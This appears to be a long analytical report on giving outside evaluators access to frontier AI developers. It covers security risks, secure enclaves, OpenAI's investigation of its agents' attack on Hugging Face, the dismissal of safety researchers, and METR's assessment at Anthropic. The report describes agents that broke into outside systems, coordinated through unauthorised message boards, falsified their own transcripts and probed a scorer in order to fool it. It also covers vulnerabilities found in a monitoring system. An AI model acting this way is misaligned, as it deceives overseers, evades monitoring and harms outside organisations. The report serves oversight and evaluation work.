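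The central table, the Access–Risk Matrix, rates types of access against security risks. A rating is high if the access is a main route for the threat, medium if it clearly helps an attacker, and low if it contributes only indirectly. The ratings, which the authors call indicative, reflect how much the access helps an attacker rather than how much harm would follow.

In the summary below, "reconstruction" means learning enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model, "misuse" means using the model to cause real-world harm, and "lingering access" means access that stays open after the evaluation ends.

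| Type of access | Risks rated high | Risks rated medium |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Jailbreaks | Model theft, misuse, stolen credentials, lingering access |
| Reading the model's internals | Model theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaks, misuse, stolen credentials |
| Changing the model's internals | Tampering, jailbreaks, misuse, lingering access | Model theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials |
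| Configuration, such as hidden instructions | None | Jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, lingering access |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Tampering, misuse, stolen credentials |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaks, stolen credentials |
| Tools and connected systems | Lingering access | Jailbreaks |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, lingering access | Model theft, tampering, misuse, accidental exposure |

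Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access, and queries and test results the least dangerous overall. Even queries carry some risk of theft, because an attacker can train a copy of a model on its answers.

The RUSI framework lists technical, procedural and contractual safeguards for each risk. To guard against theft, for example, the developer can keep the weights in an environment that doesn't allow exports, both sides can review logs of the evaluator's sessions, and the contract can require the evaluator to destroy its data. The developer is responsible for all the technical measures, and the two sides share responsibility for most of the others.

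The framework's row for tools and connected systems includes API credentials but has no rating for their theft, a risk that another table in the paper lists. The framework also has no set of safeguards against tampering, one of the main dangers of the riskiest access. The closest is a recommendation, listed under jailbreaks, to confine any retraining to an isolated environment.

Hurel and colleagues also concentrate on human attackers and human error, and largely leave aside misbehaviour by models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet while working in or with the test environment of Irregular, an outside evaluator, and then broken into the systems of three organisations. Meta blamed a similar breach by its own model on a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to a news report quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also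 hacked another company during testing* (2026). A developer therefore needs to know whether an evaluator can contain a model as well as keep a secret.

### From one risk to its safeguards

Hurel and colleagues rate the combination of queries and stolen credentials as medium risk, and METR's March incident belongs in that category. They warn that evaluators' credentials could leak, or that evaluators could store or share them carelessly. Several of the safeguards they recommend can be checked against the incident.

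- **Strong logins.** METR's staff already used phishing-resistant logins, but these don't protect an API key once someone has it.
- **Minimum permissions.** This worked, because the key gave access only to public models.
- **Monitoring for unusual use.** This failed for three weeks, while the attacker used an average of nearly $29,000 worth of credits a day.
- **Security assessment before access.** METR would probably have passed, since the flaw was on a personal server that an assessor might never have heard about.
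- **Notice of a breach.** METR told the developer after discovering the theft.

Automatic expiry of credentials, which the framework lists under lingering access, might also have helped. But the attacker had installed a backdoor on the server and could have used it to take a replacement key.

In a more serious case in April, a small online group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, the group used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor on evaluations. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had described the model as too dangerous to release. The matrix rates both cases medium, although the METR key gave access only to models that anyone could use.

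### Testing a model without taking it away

Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the material on their premises. Evaluators can work there on the developers' computers, as outside investigators did on supervised devices at OpenAI in 2026. This makes copying harder, but it also lets developers watch what the evaluators look at.

Another way is to let evaluators query data they can't copy. The evaluator receives mock data with the same structure as the real data and uses it to write an analysis program. The owner reads the program, approves it and runs it on the real data, and the evaluator gets only the result. According to *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023), the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online, planned to let researchers audit the recommendation systems of Twitter and Microsoft using PySyft,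 a program first developed to train models on data that stays with its owners. But the owner sees every query in advance and can refuse the awkward ones. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy too, because without it their independence and results are hard to trust.

A secure enclave can give both the developer and the evaluator privacy. It is a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so that even the company operating the computer can't read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. The developer and the evaluator each check this fingerprint against the software they agreed on. If it matches, the developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the test questions. After both have approved the code, the enclave runs the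 test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The auditor and the developer may also want to hide parts of their code from each other. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a program to check that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

### A pilot with Google's Gemini

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes a small trial in 2024 that involved staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The trial used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and, as Trask, Messing and colleagues report, five rows of biology data.

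In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test with real secrets on both sides (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI tested the commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from a reserve held by the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and no model had previously been exposed to them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined, the nonprofit that develops PySyft, reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers.

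The procedure worked, but Trask, Messing and colleagues published no scores, so readers learned nothing about the model's safety. The pilot also fell short of its design. Running Gemini entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI had to accept some code it couldn't inspect. Google's services signed and verified the enclave's fingerprint, which required extra trust in Google.

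The evaluators had to trust Google for another reason. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude against them, and here Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner. A better test of the method would use a cloud provider with no stake in the result.

Computing overhead is a smaller obstacle. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a figure of less than 5%, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that protected models can run almost as fast as unprotected ones on newer chips. Legal agreements and code review took more effort. The pilot also used only one chip, while the largest models need many linked together.

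Enclaves can also have ordinary software flaws. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the enclave system that WhatsApp uses for AI features and found 28 problems, eight of them high severity (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

An enclave would have addressed METR's concern in November 2025 that OpenAI might keep METR's test questions, but not its questions about how OpenAI had trained the model. A signature on the software also does not prove that the weights inside the enclave are the ones customers use.

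### Which secrets need protection from evaluators?

The danger of theft grows when evaluators receive the weights. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. But technology protects weights better than it protects any other secret, since nobody can memorise billions of numbers. If evaluators can run their tests on a machine that the weights never leave, the risk of theft is a reason to provide one rather than to refuse access.

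Training methods are harder to protect, so the security objection is strongest for them. An evaluator could read one page, remember a valuable idea and later use it at a rival company. Supervised computers don't prevent that, so the developer has to rely on vetting, contracts and cooling-off periods.

It is weaker for stolen credentials. The matrix rates this risk medium for six of the eight types of access, including plain queries, so a developer that limits evaluators to queries still faces that risk. Deeper access does make a theft more damaging, which is a good reason to give each credential as few permissions as possible.

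It is less clear whether records of incidents and internal decisions should count as secrets. A report describing an unrepaired flaw could help an attacker, whereas a memo showing that managers ignored a failed test would mostly embarrass the company. The developer can call both sensitive. METR's own scheme places internal incidents in its top category, alongside model architectures and training methods.

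An evaluator can separate the two motives by offering to read the document on the developer's computer, without taking copies or notes. A developer that still refuses can't be worried about copying, and should explain what the evaluator could remember and who could use it. There may be a legitimate commercial reason, such as an unannounced release date, and Anthropic has cited commercial reasons for some redactions in METR's work. But a developer should not present a commercial reason as a security one, because it doesn't justify withholding as much from the public.

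There is little evidence that evaluators endanger developers' secrets. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical and that many of their examples did not involve evaluators. But companies disclose few incidents, so the public record may understate the problem.

### The cost to small evaluators

METR secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It can afford a head of security and outside consultants, but it still lost control of a key for three weeks. Hurel and colleagues recommend that every evaluator pass a security assessment before receiving access. They also recommend staff screening, training and rules for storing transcripts. They don't estimate what these measures would cost.

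Much of the cost of security is the same for small and large evaluators. If a security engineer, a consultant and certification cost $400,000 a year (an invented figure), that would be 2% of a $20 million budget but half of an $800,000 one. A university group planning a single study could not afford it. Requiring the same security of every evaluator would therefore leave the work to a few well-funded organisations, and developers would face fewer independent critics.

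Developers could instead base their security demands on how much access an evaluator gets. An evaluator who only queries a public model hardly needs METR's defences, particularly if the key expires quickly and has a spending limit. For deeper work, the developer could provide the secure machines, which would save small evaluators money but give the developer more control over the evaluators' tools. Spending limits don't have that drawback, and one on METR's key would have stopped the March theft long before it reached $600,000.

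## OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach: outside investigators and dismissed staff

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI brought in outside investigators, who published their findings on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Five weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including the investigators' main technical contact.

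### What METR said an investigator needs

On July 28, METR published a note on how outsiders could investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the questions METR wanted answered. Among other things, METR wanted to know which models took part in the misbehaviour, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. It also wanted to know the cause, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would address that.

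The questions about training matter because transcripts, the records of what an agent did and wrote, can show that it decided to join an attack but not why models like it tend to do so. If training had rewarded agents for passing tests by any means, closing one route to Hugging Face would not remove the tendency. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

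OpenAI agreed to a narrower one the next day. The table compares METR's list with the access described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

| METR's requirement | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
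| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' raw reasoning |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| For deeper work, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's note and covered the models, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and any concealment or collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test itself, a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, had contributed. It had, because agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the test's target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way.

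Everything else was out of scope, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The outside investigators could therefore judge what the agents had done but not how well OpenAI had controlled them.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, both of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits.

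The investigators began on the evening of July 29 with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and part of the agents' message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and the full board of 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The full board arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data were.

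On August 3 the investigators sent OpenAI a list of further data that would settle this. OpenAI said the data would take too long to assemble, but invited them back for two days to ask about the data they already had. During that visit they estimated that their transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity, and said so in their second draft. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale, put the share at about 30%, and invited them back again. This time it gave them about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

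To check the new collection, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had AI agents look for the sender of each. The search found the likely sender of 99. One miss in 100 gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 4.7% for the share of messages from agents missing from the collection. This roughly fits the investigators' own estimate that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they put the share of activity they could read at a bit over 90%.

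The investigators did not discover until their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, for example by making a harmless command appear in the record while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts contained small tests of this kind, which an earlier search for deception had missed. The investigators also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, usually meant a particular agent that had organised much of the work. If they had published after the planned two days, they would have missed the falsified records and might have misreported what "PHASEONE" meant.

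The investigators also concluded that the agents had broken into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had originally said that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. An AI classifier sorted 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by their main motive. It put about 60 down as trying to learn about the scorer and about 30 as looking for solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check the classification carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

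### What the investigators could not establish

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the investigators could review what the model had done but not test what it would do in other circumstances.

The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of records. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redactions. OpenAI also reported that by July 19 the agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, which OpenAI did not copy until July 20. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the entries but could not rule it out.

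A less obvious weakness was the investigators' reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. About 5% of the agents on the board ran on the same model. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's use of stolen credentials was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. A model from another developer would have been a useful check, though OpenAI would have had to let a rival's product read its transcripts.

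### What OpenAI could remove

The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. At the top of the public report, the investigators stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

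OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. They said they worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

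Those conclusions were embarrassing enough to suggest that OpenAI did not suppress the main findings, but a reader can't tell how much milder the wording became. The investigators' most useful right was probably to say what they had not seen. The first two drafts each described a gap in the data, and both times OpenAI invited the investigators back to address it.

### A separate exercise under stricter terms

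During this investigation, METR and Redwood Research also worked on a separate project at OpenAI. From July 21 to August 11, they tested the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, each organisation sent one researcher, and the two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. But OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

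The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood Research had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on October 22, more than ten weeks after the exercise ended. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, citing CNBC, reports that the pilot was never meant to provide full public transparency.

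OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the October summary, and METR and Redwood Research could not independently disclose what it had redacted. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had assured readers that their report noted any important omission, but the October summary came with no such assurance. There is a reasonable case for keeping the details of a monitoring system secret, since they could help someone evade it, including an AI agent that found the report online. That doesn't explain why the evaluators could not independently say that something had been left out. The evaluators expected more transparency in future work.

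### Three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A news article in September had described a design in OpenAI's model Astra that improved performance but made the model's reasoning less visible to people, and OpenAI set out to find the article's source.

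Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal messages to an outside safety researcher to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal identifies the outsider as Ryan Greenblatt, who had spent six days at OpenAI that summer investigating the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt denies any leak, according to Exame's *OpenAI demitiu pesquisadores após investigar chats no Signal, diz jornal* (2026).

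OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they had described in public. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI also denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Exame adds that OpenAI called Signal an unauthorised channel but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

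Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

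The three also wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied being the source of the September article and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They asked OpenAI not to use the dismissals as a pretext to abandon its plan for outside evaluators. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and was finalising contracts with evaluators.

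### What remains unproven

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled or which rule they broke. The three have not shown that they kept every secret, and it is hard to see how they could, since the messages that might prove or disprove a leak have disappeared. People use disappearing messages to hide leaks, but also as an ordinary precaution.

The two accounts could both be true. OpenAI could have dismissed Korbak over how he talked to outsiders, which he says is the reason it gave him, and still have had no objection to his opinions on safety, as it insists. The open question is whether he told outsiders anything he wasn't allowed to. Greenblatt's two roles make this harder to judge. He worked for Redwood Research but, according to Wijk and colleagues, had investigated the Hugging Face attack as a contractor for METR, so a message to him might have been part of Korbak's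 job or unrelated to it.

Developers closely guard the subject of the suspected leak. Even Anthropic, which gave METR much wider access in October, told its staff not to share model architectures. But designs that hide a model's reasoning are also a safety matter, and the three had raised concerns about them inside OpenAI. An employee might have found it difficult to ask for an outside opinion on the danger without describing the design.

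It is also possible that OpenAI made a mistake. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as partly wishing that the cause of the dismissals was a badly run investigation, with "paranoia and lack of sleep" after a difficult summer. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, which some had feared it would cut off, and three other evaluators. It says one of the four may publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or there is independent proof.

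### Why evaluators need willing staff

The Hugging Face investigation shows what outsiders can learn from staff. Researchers at OpenAI explained how they had put the transcripts together, which the investigators needed to know to identify what was missing. One researcher helped them check the 18.8 million other entries in the system that held the message board, and confirmed that these did not look like deliberate messages. Several mentioned that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Another said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they had followed one another's requests so readily. The investigators could not pursue this last point because it was outside the agreed scope, but they might not have known about it without the researcher.

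The investigators only needed these people to be forthcoming when asked about the data and the agents' behaviour, not to reveal a scandal. But an employee who fears for their job can answer truthfully and still leave out anything the questions did not strictly require.

Suppose an evaluator interviews nine employees, three of whom know about a problem, and each of the three independently has a 50% chance of mentioning it. The evaluator then has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.5³) of hearing about it. If fear reduces each person's chance to 10%, the evaluator's chance falls to about 27% (1 − 0.9³). The evaluator would see nine cooperative interviews in either case and could not tell that anything had changed.

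Nobody has measured whether the dismissals had this effect. Wang said she worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni said former colleagues feared that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account. Balesni and Wang are parties to the dispute, and the colleagues have not spoken publicly. Still, Wang's worry is plausible whichever side is right about the dismissals, because staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it.

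### Which protections would apply

Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The legal meaning of "whistleblower" is narrower, and protection usually depends on both what the employee said and whom they told.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report in good faith, even if they can't prove that anyone broke the law (Luskin, 2025, *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*). It would cover reports of breaches of federal law involving AI, weaknesses that could let someone steal the technology, and inadequate responses to a concrete and specific risk to public safety, public health or national security.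 Workers could report to Congress, the attorney general, most federal regulators and law enforcement agencies, a supervisor, or the company's compliance programme.

A private evaluator such as METR is not on that list. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a similar limit. It protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of that law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. Korbak's warnings to his managers about monitoring might therefore qualify under either text, though the same warnings to METR probably would not. A court would still have to find the danger specific enough and accept that the warnings had led to his dismissal.

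OpenAI's own promises in 2024 also did not mention outside evaluators, who had a much smaller role at the time. That year, former employees complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's staff agreements could penalise people for going to regulators. OpenAI answered that it had removed its non-disparagement terms and that its policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

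An employee who talks to an evaluator is thus protected mainly by the employer's permission. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi writes that whether those rules are clear and good will be "a key early test". OpenAI could write a rule that names the approved channels and the off-limits subjects, and promise not to punish anyone who follows it. Such a rule would protect OpenAI's secrets better than a vague one, and if OpenAI had to dismiss someone for breaking it, the remaining staff would know what to avoid.

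## METR inside Anthropic: employee-like access and a redacted report

On October 15, 2026, two weeks after OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR already had people at Anthropic for a project, begun in August, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that the two arrangements are separate. Anthropic could remove much more from METR's report on the August project than its promises for the new arrangement allow.

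| | Acceleration assessment | Embedded programme |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | August 12 to October 29, 2026 | Announced October 15, 2026 |
| METR's staff | Equal to about 2.5 full-time people | Six people |
| Subject | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| What Anthropic may redact | Any non-public information | Narrowly defined material |
| What METR may say about redactions | That they exist, and whether its findings depend on them | Whether it thinks they are justified |

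### Eleven weeks on one question

METR published the results of the first project on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It studied this acceleration because AI systems that greatly speed up AI development could cause extreme and risky abilities to appear suddenly, according to a German reprint of its text (uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

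METR took no payment from Anthropic. It did receive free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff held about 15 interviews and saw a lot of internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, lists this data from METR's own description. It included test scores for unreleased models, years of figures on the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods, and the computing power used for training. METR also saw headcounts, staff surveys, the amount of code each team produced, spending on AI agents, and forecasts for a future model.

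In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information from METR because it considered it too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics for the same reason. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so Anthropic was not hiding a finding, but outsiders still have no independent figure for how much of its computing power goes to safety.

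Two Anthropic researchers, who METR believes know as much as anyone at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration, helped METR throughout. They met METR's team often, collected data, carried out analyses and commented on METR's work. Their expertise was useful, but relying on them also meant that Anthropic employees shaped how METR saw much of the evidence. Even with their help, METR changed its mind several times about what might slow Anthropic down, as it received more detailed information.

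One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR disclosed the conflict, as it promises to do with any conflict of interest it can't remove. Few people have the skills for this work, and the developers they evaluate are the most likely to want to hire them, so such conflicts will probably recur.

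### How METR arrived at "about twice"

METR's main measure was a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. METR compared how fast the score had risen before and after October 2025:

acceleration = yearly growth in the score since October 2025 / yearly growth before October 2025.

The result was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), meaning Anthropic made about as much progress on these tests in one year as in the previous two.

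Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The first explanation would presumably mean that 1.9 exaggerates the change, while the second would be a reason to distrust the 1.4.

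The figure also depends on models that nobody outside could test. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 when it released its model Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher number because it added newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them by the codenames METR received, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. thezvi thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and that the pace did not change lastingly. If Anthropic releases these three models, outsiders could test them and check that part of METR's estimate.

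METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of it, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Researchers told METR that AI was helping them work faster and was not yet making the most important advances on its own, though they saw "signs of life" there.

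Staff gave a much higher estimate of the benefit to themselves. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. For instance, if a project spends half its time on work that AI makes 12 times faster and the other half waiting for experiments to finish, the project becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. An answer of 12 could therefore be accurate and still be consistent with METR's estimate.

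METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the staff on the project accepted this estimate, though they disagreed about parts of the evidence.

The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how much faster Anthropic's models are improving at broader work. It could be too high if the index gives too much weight to answers that are easy to check, or if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low if growth has sped up again very recently, or if the index misses some of the models' growing real-world effect. Models also already score near the maximum on many of Anthropic's tests, which makes further progress hard to see.

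According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR changed its mind, which is a modest reason to trust the estimate because it suggests that the team wasn't just looking for what it already believed.

### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it was and was not able to discuss. The evidence METR saw but could not describe included key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.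 The comparison below shows what METR saw and what it could tell the public.

| Subject | What METR saw | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Scores for internal models, sample tasks and answers | The trend, its confidence interval and the results of alternative methods |
| Training methods | Years of data on their efficiency | No estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Computing power | Training compute in many areas | That faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration |
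| Bottlenecks | Detailed evidence that changed METR's view several times | That METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but was not confident |
| Future models | Forecasts | No forecasts |
| Staff's experience | About 15 interviews and surveys by team | Summaries and some poll results |

Readers can judge how fast Anthropic is progressing better than they can judge why. They have the benchmark trend and METR's alternative estimates, which show how fragile the figure of 1.9 is. METR's own range, from 1.3 to 3, is slightly wider than the benchmark's statistical interval. The confidential evidence evidently did not make METR's estimate of the speed more precise, although it may have helped convince METR that the acceleration was real.

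By contrast, readers have to take largely on trust both the 80% figure and the judgement that no major bottleneck is in sight. These two conclusions matter most for what happens next, because if AI is causing the acceleration and nothing is about to slow it, better models could make the research faster still. The redactions also make it easy to overlook METR's caution. thezvi writes that there are "no clear bottlenecks in the way" and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. METR says only that it did not see a major bottleneck and may have missed one. Without the evidence, readers can't tell how likely it is that METR missed one.

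METR acknowledges that its report does not achieve "transparency on evidence", and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for questions this serious. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it into one picture. Review by other experts would be especially helpful when evidence is this hard to interpret.

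### McCandlish's defence

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement that McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, posted on the day METR published. He writes that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions and that he shares many of them. "We redacted a lot," he adds, and he accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he thinks it would be wrong to reveal exactly what drives the speed-up, because that information is commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR is worried about.

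The second reason is serious. If a redacted page described a training technique, publishing it could let a competitor copy the technique, which would speed up the progress whose risks the report is about. The reason applies less well to measurements. A competitor who learns that Anthropic's methods became more efficient by some factor does not learn how to do the same, although the number might show which line of research is worth pursuing. The items in METR's table include estimates and intermediate measures, so Anthropic probably removed at least some measurements.

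Readers also can't separate the safety reason from the commercial one. Publishing information that would "accelerate other AI developers" would shrink Anthropic's lead, whether or not it also made the world more dangerous. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest offering ever. McCandlish deserves some credit for naming both reasons when he could have mentioned only safety.

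METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, which was awkward for a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow down. That is a reason not to assume that Anthropic used the redactions to hide a bad result. However, investors may have been pleased by the finding, so its publication is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat one that harmed it commercially.

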